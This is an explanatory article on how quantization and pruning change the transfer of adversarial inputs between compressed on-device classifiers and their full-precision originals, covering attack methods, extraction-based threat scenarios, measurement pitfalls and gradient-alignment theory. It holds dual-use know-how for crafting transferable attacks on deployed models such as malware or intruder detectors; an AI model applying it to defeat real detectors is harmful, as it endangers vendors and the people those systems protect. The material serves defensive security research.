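# How quantization and pruning affect the transfer of adversarial inputs to and from full-precision models

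## What are compressed models, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses constants, called weights, learned during training. Engineers usually train with each weight stored as a 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point number, and even a modest network can have a million weights. Model compression reduces the memory and computation a network needs while keeping most of its accuracy. The two most common forms are quantization, which stores the numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets weights to zero or removes whole groups of them. The uncompressed network is called the full-precision model or, in work on pruning, the dense model.

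An adversarial input is one that someone has made small, deliberate changes to so that a model gets it wrong. An attack transfers when an input crafted on one model, the surrogate, also fools another, the target. Attacks often transfer, and can do so even between networks that different people trained separately. A compressed model and its original are more closely related than such networks, because the compressed model usually began as a copy.

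### Why vendors ship a compressed copy

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI models on phones, gives the usual reasons for running a model on the device: personal data stays there, answers are faster, and the feature works offline. The obstacles are limited space and power. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) gives the example of a typical small microcontroller, which has 384 kilobytes of working memory and at most 2 megabytes of flash storage. A million 32-bit weights take up 4 megabytes, which is too much for that storage, but they fit at 8 bits because they take up only 1 megabyte.

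The model on a phone tends to be derived from the server model's own weights, which makes the two models similar. A vendor could avoid this similarity by training the small model separately, on different data and with a different architecture, but Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) explain the drawbacks in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. The vendor would have to maintain two training pipelines, gather two datasets and fix bugs twice, and a small model trained from scratch is often less accurate than one derived from a large model.

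Attackers can also get that file. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who recover models by reverse engineering the app or dumping the device's memory. This gives them white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can compute anything from them. The server model normally offers only black-box access, where an attacker can send inputs and read the answers but risks a ban after too many tries.

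### Adversarial inputs and the attacks that make them

Write f(x) for the class that a model assigns to an input x. An attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Under the L∞ norm, no single input value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. A common L∞ budget for images is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. Budgets do not carry over from one kind of data to another. For example, *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a study of brain-signal decoders, uses values from 0.001 to 0.01 on rescaled signals. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

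Most attacks start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss J is the number that training drives down, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small nudge makes the model's error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step of full size in that direction:

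x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The reason so crude a step works is that small changes add up. Take a single unit that multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight of average size 0.01. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by about 0.96, although no one pixel has changed visibly. FGSM's aim is speed, though, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that it was never meant to find the smallest change that works.

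The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the single step with many small ones. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the result to stay within ε of the original input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but it usually starts from a random point within that distance and sometimes uses several restarts. Rehman and Shafique, for example, run 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of five random starts. DeepFool, another iterative attack, treats the model as linear around the current input and moves towards the nearest class boundary, which tends to give very small perturbations.

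The Carlini-Wagner attack comes from the 2016 paper just mentioned, and instead of fixing a budget it searches for the smallest change that succeeds. In the L2 version it minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ),

where Z_i is the model's raw score for class i, y is again the correct class, and a search sets the constant c. The quantity κ (kappa) is the confidence setting. At κ = 0, the choice of Bernhard and colleagues, the second term has nothing left to gain once a wrong class draws level with the right one, and the finished input sits barely across the boundary. A larger κ rewards the attack for pushing on until the wrong class leads by that margin. This matters for transfer, because an input that only just fools the surrogate has little to spare if the target's boundary lies somewhere slightly different.

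A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most inputs it is added to, so the attacker computes it once rather than separately for each image.

Other attacks estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) moves one input value up and then down by a small amount h and divides the difference in output by 2h. For the 3,072 values of that small colour image, one complete gradient takes 6,144 evaluations. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) shifts all the values at once in a random direction and gets a rough estimate of the whole gradient from two evaluations. These attacks are slower, but they still work when the model's own gradients are useless.

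Most of these attacks are close to a decade old, but they are still standard. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), for example, proposes a defence for models on devices and tests it against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

### Quantization

The usual scheme for 8-bit integers (int8) maps real numbers onto 256 evenly spaced levels. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the version that Google built into its TensorFlow Lite software. It needs a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring levels, and a zero-point z, which is the integer that stands for the real number 0. In the notation of Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a real number x becomes the integer

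q = clamp(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1),

where b is the number of bits and clamping replaces anything outside the range with its nearest end. To read the number back, the software computes s · (q − z).

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1.00 to 1.55. Dividing this range of 2.55 into 256 levels leaves 255 gaps, so the scale s is 0.01, and a zero-point z of 100 maps −1.00 to the integer 0. A weight of 0.237 divided by s is 23.7, which rounds to 24, and adding the zero-point gives 124. Converting back gives 0.01 × (124 − 100) = 0.24, an error of 0.003. Inside the range, the error never exceeds half the scale, here 0.005. With 4 bits, the same range has only 16 levels, so the scale grows to 0.17 and the same weight comes back as 0.17.

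Quantization always represents zero exactly. Jacob and colleagues require this because networks pad the borders of images with zeros. A useful side effect is that weights pruned to zero stay at zero after quantization.

Bit width alone does not determine the grid, so two 4-bit models can differ in how coarsely they round values and how much they clip them. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020) uses fixed-point numbers, which assign a set number of bits to the whole part and the rest to the fraction. The paper's 4-bit format has one integer bit and three fractional bits, so its steps are 1/8 wide regardless of the layer's weights, and it clips anything too large for the single integer bit.

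A model can be quantized after training or with rounding simulated during training. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model, using at most a small set of sample inputs to choose the ranges. At 8 bits, this usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.07 to 75.87 percent. Accuracy falls more in small models and at low bit widths, where quantization-aware training (QAT) can be used instead. QAT simulates the rounding on each forward pass but keeps the underlying weights in floating point so that training can still adjust them by tiny amounts. It usually starts from a trained full-precision model, so the result is also a derived model, but further training has changed its weights.

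Other methods train a network at low precision from the start, so it may never have had a full-precision version. Binary Connect, for example, restricts weights to −1 and 1 on the forward pass. The full-precision network used for comparison is then a second network, with the same architecture and training data but separately trained weights. If attacks fail to transfer between the two, the cause may be the low precision or just the separate training.

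A vendor must also decide what to round. Weight-only quantization mainly shrinks the file. Rounding the activations too, which are the intermediate values passed between layers, lets the chip work in integers throughout. According to Nagel and colleagues, going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Rounding weights and rounding activations have quite different effects for an attacker. Rounding the weights only changes their values, so the gradient with respect to the input still exists. Rounding the activations puts a step function between input and output, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined.

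The straight-through estimator (STE) gets round this by pretending. The forward pass rounds as usual; when the software computes gradients, it treats the rounding as if its slope were 1 (and as 0 for values that fell outside the range and were clipped). Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who applied it to units that output only 0 or 1. They call it "clearly a biased estimator", and note that it gets the sign of the gradient right for a single layer but offers no such guarantee through several. (Some authors now reserve the name for a more careful estimator for units that fire at random, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) does. Work on quantized models nearly always means the slope-of-1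 rule.)

Quantization-aware training (QAT) relies on the straight-through estimator (STE), as do FGSM and PGD attacks on a model with rounded activations. The attacker therefore follows an approximate gradient instead of the true one. This can cause gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial inputs that exist.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Zhao and colleagues describe this as multiplying the weight table W, entry by entry, by a mask M, which is 0 where |W| is below a threshold α and 1 elsewhere. With α = 0.1, the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 become 0.8, 0, 0.3 and −0.6. The sparsity, or share of weights removed, is 25 percent, and the density, or share kept, is 75 percent. Some studies report sparsity and others density, so it is easy to misread their graphs.

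Large networks tolerate a surprising amount of pruning. Zhao and colleagues cite early work by Song Han and others that cut the parameters of the image classifier AlexNet ninefold and those of VGG16 thirteenfold. Pruning on that scale normally requires fine-tuning, a further round of training in which the remaining weights adjust to make up for the missing ones. In Han's procedure, a pruned weight stays at zero permanently, whereas dynamic network surgery, the method Zhao and colleagues use, restores it if it grows large again during fine-tuning. With either method, the pruned and fine-tuned model differs from the original in its remaining weights as well as its missing ones.

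Filter pruning removes whole filters rather than individual weights. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides across a picture to detect one pattern. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes methods that rank filters by a property such as the sum of their absolute weights and delete the lowest-ranked ones. The result is an ordinary dense network with fewer filters, which runs faster on any chip. Setting scattered individual weights to zero saves time only where the hardware or software can skip the zeros.

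### Three directions of attack

*To Compress Or Not To Compress*, by Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Robert Mullins and Ross Anderson at the University of Cambridge, provides the taxonomy that best fits this subject. It separates three scenarios by which model the attacker uses to craft the input and which model the input is used against. The study was first posted in 2018 and appeared at the MLSys conference in 2019; a 2020 revision lists Zhao first.

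In the simplest case, the attacker crafts adversarial inputs on the compressed model and uses them against that same model. An attacker could do this by buying the product and taking it apart. The inputs don't have to transfer to another model, so the result serves mainly as a baseline for the other two cases.

An attack can also transfer from the full-precision model to the compressed one. For example, suppose a firm compresses a publicly available model and builds it into a device. Without opening the device, an attacker can find the public model, craft adversarial inputs on it and try them on the device.

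The remaining direction, from compressed to full, should worry a vendor that keeps a valuable model hidden on its servers but gives customers a compressed version. The Cambridge group's first example is anti-virus software, some of which runs neural-network malware detection partly offline. Malware could analyse the compressed detector on the machine it has infected, work out how to evade the full model, and so defeat the firm's other products. Their second example is an alarm company that puts a compressed intruder detector into consumer-grade CCTV cameras. An intelligence agency that buys one of these cameras in a shop may learn from it how to defeat the government systems that the company derived from the same full model, too.

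In this last case, an attack transfers in both directions, from a compressed model to the hidden original and then to other compressed models. The group compares this risk to software flaws such as Heartbleed, which required patches on thousands of unrelated systems. In their experiments, attacks largely transferred in both directions. More recently, *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) looks directly at transfer between devices. It describes an attacker who unpacks one mobile app, runs a white-box attack on the model inside and uses the result against other devices that use the same model or app.

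Hong and colleagues formalize the compressed-to-full case as a game in which the attacker has the device model's weights and can send the server a limited number of queries. They measure the attacker's effort only by the number of queries used. A pure transfer attack uses none, because the attacker crafts the input entirely on the phone's copy and sends the server only the finished result.

This assumes that the attacker can extract a usable copy of the device model. Vendors can obfuscate the file or run part of the model in a protected area of the chip, and Huang and colleagues find that many published attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how the vendor deployed them. For attacks that transfer from the full-precision model to the compressed one, the attacker doesn't need to extract anything if the original is public, but must correctly guess which public model the vendor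 started from.

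## How is transfer between a compressed model and its original measured?

### The source-by-target matrix

The Cambridge group's three scenarios are three cells of a grid with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. In the fourth cell, the full-precision model is attacked with inputs crafted on itself. Rehman and Shafique report all four cells for EEGNet, a small network that sorts brain signals into four classes, and an int8 version made by post-training quantization (PTQ). They used PGD with a budget of 0.005. Each number below is an adversarial accuracy, the percentage of inputs the target still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

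| Crafted on | Tried on full-precision model | Tried on int8 model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 22.83 | 22.78 |
| Int8 model | 22.92 | 22.57 |

With no attack, the full-precision model gets 57.39 percent right and the int8 model 57.42 percent.

Along a row, the adversarial inputs stay the same and the target changes. In the top row, inputs crafted on the full-precision model work about equally well on both models. A row can mislead if one target is harder to fool than the other, whichever model the inputs come from. Down a column, the target stays the same and the surrogate changes, which isolates how much the attack weakens when the inputs are crafted on a model other than the target. In the int8 column, inputs crafted on the int8 model leave it 22.57 percent accurate and those crafted on the full-precision model leave it 22.78 percent accurate, so an attacker without access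 to the int8 model does only 0.21 points worse. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the white-box results, where surrogate and target are the same model, and each is the benchmark for its column.

Rehman and Shafique turn the column comparison into a ratio, transfer efficiency:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct).

The three terms are the target's accuracy without an attack, its accuracy on inputs crafted on the other model, and its accuracy on inputs crafted on the target itself. For the int8 column this gives (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994, where 1 would mean that the transferred inputs reduce accuracy as much as those crafted on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction by dividing the success rate of the transferred attack by that of a white-box attack on the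 same target. Both ratios become erratic if the white-box attack barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Success rates and their denominators

Here g is the target model, x′ᵢ is the adversarial version of the i-th test input, and yᵢ is its correct label. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs for which g(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ. The unconditional success rate is the remaining share, for which g(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Among the inputs that fooled the surrogate, the conditional success rate is the share that also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure of transfer.

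Suppose both models classify 900 inputs correctly. After the attack, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 480 of those also fool the target. The same results give a transfer rate of 53 percent if the denominator is all 900 inputs, and 60 percent if it is the 800 that fooled the surrogate.

Strictly, the unconditional rate also counts adversarial inputs that fool the target but not the surrogate. If 20 of the 100 inputs that failed on the surrogate fool the target, the rate is 500 out of 900, or 56 percent. Some studies also divide by the whole test set. If the 900 inputs came from a set of 1,000, and the target gets the other 100 wrong with or without an attack, it makes 600 errors in total. The "success rate" is then 60 percent again, but it includes 100 errors that the attack did not cause.

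*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for the conditional rate, restricted to inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack. It objects that dividing by all inputs makes the result depend on how well the attack did against the surrogate. In the example, a stronger attack that fools the surrogate on 880 inputs and still transfers 60 percent of the time would raise the first figure from 53 to 59 percent, although the models are no more alike.

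The conditional rate, however, can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 50 of the 900 inputs and 45 of those transfer, the conditional rate is 90 percent, but the attack fools the target on only 5 percent of the inputs. The 50 are probably easy cases that lie close to a boundary in both models. An attack can do this poorly on the surrogate when the surrogate is a quantized model with misleading gradients. A conditional rate is therefore hard to interpret without the surrogate's own success rate.

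### Test conditions that can reverse a conclusion

A heavily compressed model can look robust to an attack because it was already inaccurate without one. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70 percent of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy under attack was 24.01 percent, the highest of any EEGNet version they tried. But its accuracy without an attack was 25.96 percent, about the same as guessing among four classes, so there was almost no real performance for the attack to reduce. To avoid counting errors that a model makes without an attack, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) scores each detector only on the fake images that it recognised before the attack. When comparing two models, it is safer still to use only inputs that both classify correctly, so that neither is tested on easier inputs than the other.

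The perturbation budget can be too large as well as too small. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that 16/255, a common choice in work on transfer, may damage an image so much that many models fail on it whether or not they share a weakness. The paper uses 4/255 for its main test. Transfer efficiency doesn't solve this problem because, as Rehman and Shafique note, it approaches 1 when the direct and the transferred attack both push accuracy close to the lowest level they can reach.

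Measured transfer also depends on whether the attack stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary or continues further. Suppose that, in the direction of the attack, the surrogate's boundary is 1.00 units from the original input and the target's is 1.03 units away. An attack that stops at 1.01 fools only the surrogate, while one that continues to 2.00 fools both models. The same pair of models shows no transfer in the first test and complete transfer in the second. Such gaps are plausible for quantized models, since *David and Goliath* (2024), which ran ten attacks on networks for microcontrollers, reports that quantization increases the distance from an input to the boundary.

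Zhao and colleagues wanted a lower bound on transfer, so they used DeepFool, which stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, and two iterative versions of the fast gradient method. They describe all three as among the least transferable attacks available. An attacker who cares about transfer would choose a different attack, so weak transfer in their experiments is poor evidence of safety, while strong transfer is better evidence of risk.

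"The quantized model" can mean the model on a device's chip, which may compute with integers, or a simulation that rounds floating-point numbers to the same levels. Researchers usually work on the simulation because gradient attacks need usable gradients, which the model on the chip lacks. The simulation can serve as surrogate or target, but the model on the chip is easy to use only as a target. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, got around this by sending 50,000 images to the int8 model, training a separate network on its outputs and crafting their inputs on that network. This attack is realistic, but it measures transfer from a third model rather than between a compressed model and its original.

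Rehman and Shafique checked their simulation against a real device, a small Nvidia board running the company's TensorRT software. The two gave the same answer on 95 to 98 percent of inputs. For EEGNet, accuracy under attack differed by 0.19 points between them, nearly as large as the 0.21-point transfer gap in the int8 column above. The simulation is therefore accurate enough to show that transfer is nearly complete, but not to measure the remaining gap. TensorRT also fell back to 32-bit arithmetic for part of EEGNet, so the device was not running a fully integer model.

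### Derived or separately trained: the need for a control

Studies of compression have used both compressed models derived from the original and ones trained separately. A reader who overlooks this difference can easily attribute an effect of separate training to quantization.

On some inputs, a heavily pruned model can agree with its original less often than a separately trained model does. In *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for inputs that an owner could use to recognise stolen copies of a model. In their simplest version, they generated 100 synthetic images that the image classifier VGG-16 assigned to chosen classes. VGG-19, a similar but separately trained network, gave the same answer on 47 percent of them. Copies of VGG-16 with 40 to 60 percent of the weights pruned agreed on 60 percent, but copies with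 80 percent pruned agreed on only 25 percent, although their ordinary accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. The sample was small and the images were synthetic rather than slightly altered photographs, so I wouldn't apply the exact figures to ordinary adversarial inputs.

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) searched for adversarial inputs that fool a model and its copies but not independently trained models. They trained 18 networks on the original model's outputs and another 18 on the true labels, then kept the inputs that transferred to the first group but not the second. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these inputs perfectly separated new retrained copies from independent models.

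A study that trains its low-precision model separately and finds weak transfer also needs to measure, as a control, the transfer rate between two full-precision models that differ only in their random starting weights. Researchers can attribute only the shortfall below that rate to low precision. The control is also useful when the compressed model is derived from the original, because transfer well above the control rate indicates that the shared weights are helping the attack.

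Zhao and colleagues ran this control with DeepFool. They found that 7 percent of the adversarial inputs transferred between two versions of LeNet5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and 60 percent between two versions of CifarNet, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. A transfer rate of 50 percent to a compressed model would therefore be unusually high for LeNet5 but not for CifarNet. The paper plots its main results as accuracies but gives the control as a share of inputs transferred, so readers can't subtract one from the other.

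Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, also found low transfer for handwritten digits. They crafted inputs on one network, using an attack that stays close to the decision boundary, and tried them on 100 other networks that differed only in their starting weights. On average, 8 percent transferred for digits and 36 percent for CIFAR-10, where they used a larger network, VGG19. When they required the target to make the same mistake as the surrogate, the averages fell to 2 and 23 percent.

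The number of random starts a control needs depends on its purpose. *TREND* (2020) trained ten versions of ResNet18, another image classifier, and found that the number of transferred images barely changed, at 8,166 with a standard deviation of 104. Katzir and Elovici found much more variation in which individual inputs transferred. They compared two surrogates with different starting weights. Among inputs that fooled at least one target, the surrogates agreed only 27 percent of the time on whether an untargeted attack would transfer. A few pairs may therefore be enough to estimate an average rate, but not to predict which inputs will transfer. The training procedure also has to match. In *TREND*, attacks transferred easily from models trained with the SGD optimizer to models trained with the Adam optimizer, but not the other way.

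Even a good control of this kind does not account for retraining. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their compressed models for 300 or 350 passes through the training data, long enough to change the weights for reasons unrelated to pruning or rounding. A full-precision copy fine-tuned for just as long, without compression, would show how much the extra training alone reduces transfer.

### Contradictory findings in the reviews

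Studies of whether compression makes a model more robust differ in these conditions, and their results conflict. Pavlitska and colleagues found experiments in which quantization alone increased robustness and others in which it reduced it, and they found the same split for pruning. The two pruning studies that reported a benefit had both retrained their pruned models, and neither had tested them against PGD. An earlier study that did use PGD found that neither the pruned nor the original model could withstand it. In 2026, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* still describes the findings on pruning as contradictory, and suggests that the effect depends on what researchers prune, when and by what criterion, and on whether they train the model on adversarial inputs.

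These reviews deal mostly with white-box attacks, which are the diagonal of the matrix. Their disagreements also apply to transfer, because a target that is harder to fool in general will also be harder to fool with inputs made on another model. A single row of the matrix isn't enough to distinguish this general robustness from a real difference between the models.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, reproduced the conflict in a single set-up, with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial accuracy was almost zero at every bit width, so quantization seemed to make no difference. At 1/255, rounding the activations to 2 bits raised adversarial accuracy by 33 points, though gradient masking may explain part of that gain.

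Whether lower precision raised or lowered adversarial accuracy also depended on the starting weights. Li and colleagues combined quantization-aware training (QAT) with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs, and tested the resulting models at a perturbation size of 8/255. Going from 32 bits to 4 lowered adversarial accuracy slightly, from 46.83 to 45.83 percent, when training started from random weights. When it started from an ordinary pretrained model, the same reduction raised adversarial accuracy from 41.25 to 50.29 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 70.65 to 64.95 percent.

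## Why would rounding or removing weights change which attacks transfer?

Compression can make a model easier or harder to fool in general. It can also change the direction of the model's gradient, so that an attack crafted on the original model points in a slightly wrong direction for the compressed one. A short calculation separates the two effects.

### The first-order account

Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and g the gradient of the target's loss. If an attacker makes a small change δ to the input, the target's loss rises by about

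Δℓ ≈ δ · g,

which means multiplying each pixel's change by that pixel's gradient and adding up the results. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out from this what a transferred attack can achieve. Under an L2 budget, the best the attacker can do on the surrogate is a step of length ε along ĝ. Substituting that step gives

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

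where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out. The norm ‖g‖₂ is a property of the target alone and measures how sensitive it is to any attack. The cosine is the gradient alignment, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The cosine is 1 in a white-box attack, so it equals the share of the white-box rise in loss that a transferred attack achieves. At a cosine of 0.8, it achieves 80 percent of that rise, and the attacker can make up the difference with a 25 percent larger budget.

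For FGSM, which uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ,

compared with ε · Σ |gᵢ| for a white-box attack. A pixel adds its full share if its gradient has the same sign in both models, and subtracts it if the signs differ. Wrong signs on pixels with tiny gradients therefore cost the attacker very little. If the entries of the two gradients scatter like correlated bell curves, the surviving share again equals the cosine on average, so the cosine is a fair guide to FGSM as well.

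Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten 8s and 9s, with linear classifiers, small neural networks and several other kinds of model. They trained the surrogates and the targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Pairs with a higher cosine had a higher ratio of transferred to white-box error, and the correlation was statistically significant. Within one type of model, targets with larger gradients were easier to fool, but this did not always hold across types, since the logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable model. None of the models was a compressed copy of another, so the experiment supports the formula but does not measure how far compression turns a gradient.

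### Margin and curvature

An attack can raise the target's loss without causing a misclassification. To cause one, it must push the target's margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, below zero. Suppose the scores change linearly with the input, and the best possible attack crosses the target's boundary after a distance d. An attack at an angle θ to that direction crosses it after d / cos θ, so an attacker with a budget of 3d succeeds whenever cos θ is above one third.

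Attack budgets are often large enough to cross both models' decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far digit images lie from the boundaries of different models. In the attack direction, the average L2 distance to one neural network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and a second network's was only 0.32. Their attack moved each image by 5, far past both boundaries. When they trained the second network on adversarial inputs, the gap grew to 0.63, still much too small to stop the transfer.

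A large budget also allows many different attacks on the same image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough to fool the model, there can be up to 25 such directions. On one pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2.

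An attack that changes an image barely enough to fool the surrogate transfers much less often. The same researchers tried a method that can find smaller perturbations by searching only the region around an image where the surrogate is exactly linear. On the fully connected pair, 17 percent of the resulting inputs transferred, compared with 95 percent of those from a plain gradient step.

The first-order formula also assumes that the target's gradient stays the same throughout the step. Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, adds a term ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When this term is large, two models with parallel gradients at the original image can still respond differently further along the step. Tramèr and colleagues found only small entries in H for a digit classifier with smooth activation functions, and the best second-order step pointed almost exactly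 along the gradient. Most image classifiers, however, use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. These make the network linear within patches of the input space, with a gradient that jumps at the borders between patches. In a deep network, a large step may cross many borders.

Two models can also both be vulnerable to attacks that don't transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60 percent of attacks transferred between the two. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the two pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Only the quadratic model could use this pattern. Both models remained vulnerable, but the attack on each now failed on the other. A compressed copy starts with the original model's features, so it would have to lose some of them, or learn others during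 retraining, before attacks stopped transferring for this reason.

### A worked example with one layer

The simplest case for measuring how far compression turns the gradient is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Its gradient with respect to the input is its list of weights, up to a scaling factor, so the cosine between the original and compressed models' gradients equals the cosine between their weights.

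Suppose there are many weights, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, and that the quantizer covers the range from −1 to 1. At 8 bits, neighbouring levels are 2/255 = 0.0078 apart. Rounding errors spread evenly over half a gap on either side, so their variance is the gap squared divided by 12, or 0.0000051. The weights themselves have a variance of 0.0625. With r as the ratio of the first variance to the second, the cosine is

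cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + r).

At 8 bits, r is 0.000082 and the cosine is 0.99996. At 4 bits, the gap grows to 2/15 ≈ 0.133, r rises to 0.024, and the cosine falls to 0.988.

If a unit keeps only the sign of each weight, the cosine between its original and rounded weight vectors is the average absolute weight divided by the root-mean-square weight. If the original weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, this is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

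For pruning, the cosine between the original and pruned weights is the square root of the share of the total squared weight that remains. The smallest half of the weights make up only 7 percent of that total, so removing them gives a cosine of √0.93 = 0.96. The smallest 90 percent make up 56 percent, so removing them gives √0.44 = 0.66.

| Compression | Cosine | Angle | Extra L2 budget needed to match a white-box attack | Cosine after 20 random linear layers |
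|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.99996 | 0.5° | 0.004% | 0.999 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.988 | 9° | 1.2% | 0.79 |
| Signs only | 0.80 | 37° | 25% | 0.01 |
| Smallest half pruned | 0.96 | 15° | 4% | 0.48 |
| Smallest 90% pruned | 0.66 | 48° | 51% | 0.0003 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits should barely turn the gradient, while pruning half of them turns it about thirty times as far. This holds even if the weights don't closely follow a bell curve, because a few extreme weights would have to stretch the range 17-fold before the gaps at 8 bits were as wide as those at 4 bits here. Even the cosine of 0.66 is high for vectors this long, because two random directions in the 3,072-value space of a small colour image typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

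FGSM behaves a little differently on this unit. Keeping only the signs of the weights does not weaken the attack, because FGSM uses only the signs anyway. Pruning does weaken it, because FGSM does not change a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Inputs crafted on the unit with 90 percent of its weights pruned achieve only 26 percent of the white-box rise on the original. Inputs crafted on the original work as well on the pruned unit as inputs crafted on the pruned unit itself, because every surviving weight keeps its original sign. Deeper networks should show less of this imbalance, because each pixel feeds many weights and its gradient is seldom exactly zero.

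### Depth, rounded activations and retraining

Real networks have many layers. In an idealized network with wide linear layers and independent random weights, the cosines of the layers multiply, and the last column of the table gives their product. Over twenty layers, 8-bit rounding leaves the gradient almost unchanged, while pruning half the weights in each layer cuts the cosine to 0.48.

These figures give only a rough ordering and aren't predictions. The true cosine may be higher, because training tends to concentrate a layer's effect in a few strong directions, which random rounding errors disturb less. It may also be lower, because in a ReLU network the compressed copy can activate different units from the original, which rotates the gradient further.

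The example also covers weights only. With rounded activations, the measured angle depends partly on how the attacker approximates the gradient.

Retraining is a bigger gap in the account, because the calculation doesn't limit how far quantization-aware training (QAT) or fine-tuning after pruning moves the weights. Bernhard and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients when they compared 1-bit to 4-bit networks with a full-precision one, but they trained the networks separately, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. *David and Goliath* is harder to explain, because it used post-training quantization (PTQ) and still reports a cosine of 0.00 on two of its three datasets, at both 8 and 16 bits.

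### Value shift

Bernhard and colleagues offer a second explanation for poor transfer, which they call the quantization value shift. Rounding gives all activations within a small range the same value. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart. If an attack moves an activation from 0.51 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If it moves one from 0.54 to 0.56, the values round to 0.5 and 0.6, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1.

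These two outcomes balance if the activations are spread evenly across the buckets. A change of 0.02 then crosses an edge one time in five, and when it does, it becomes five times as large, so the average change stays the same. The Euclidean length of the whole change grows by a factor of about 2.2, because a few large jumps add more to it than many small ones. Rounding removes perturbations overall only if most activations are far from an edge.

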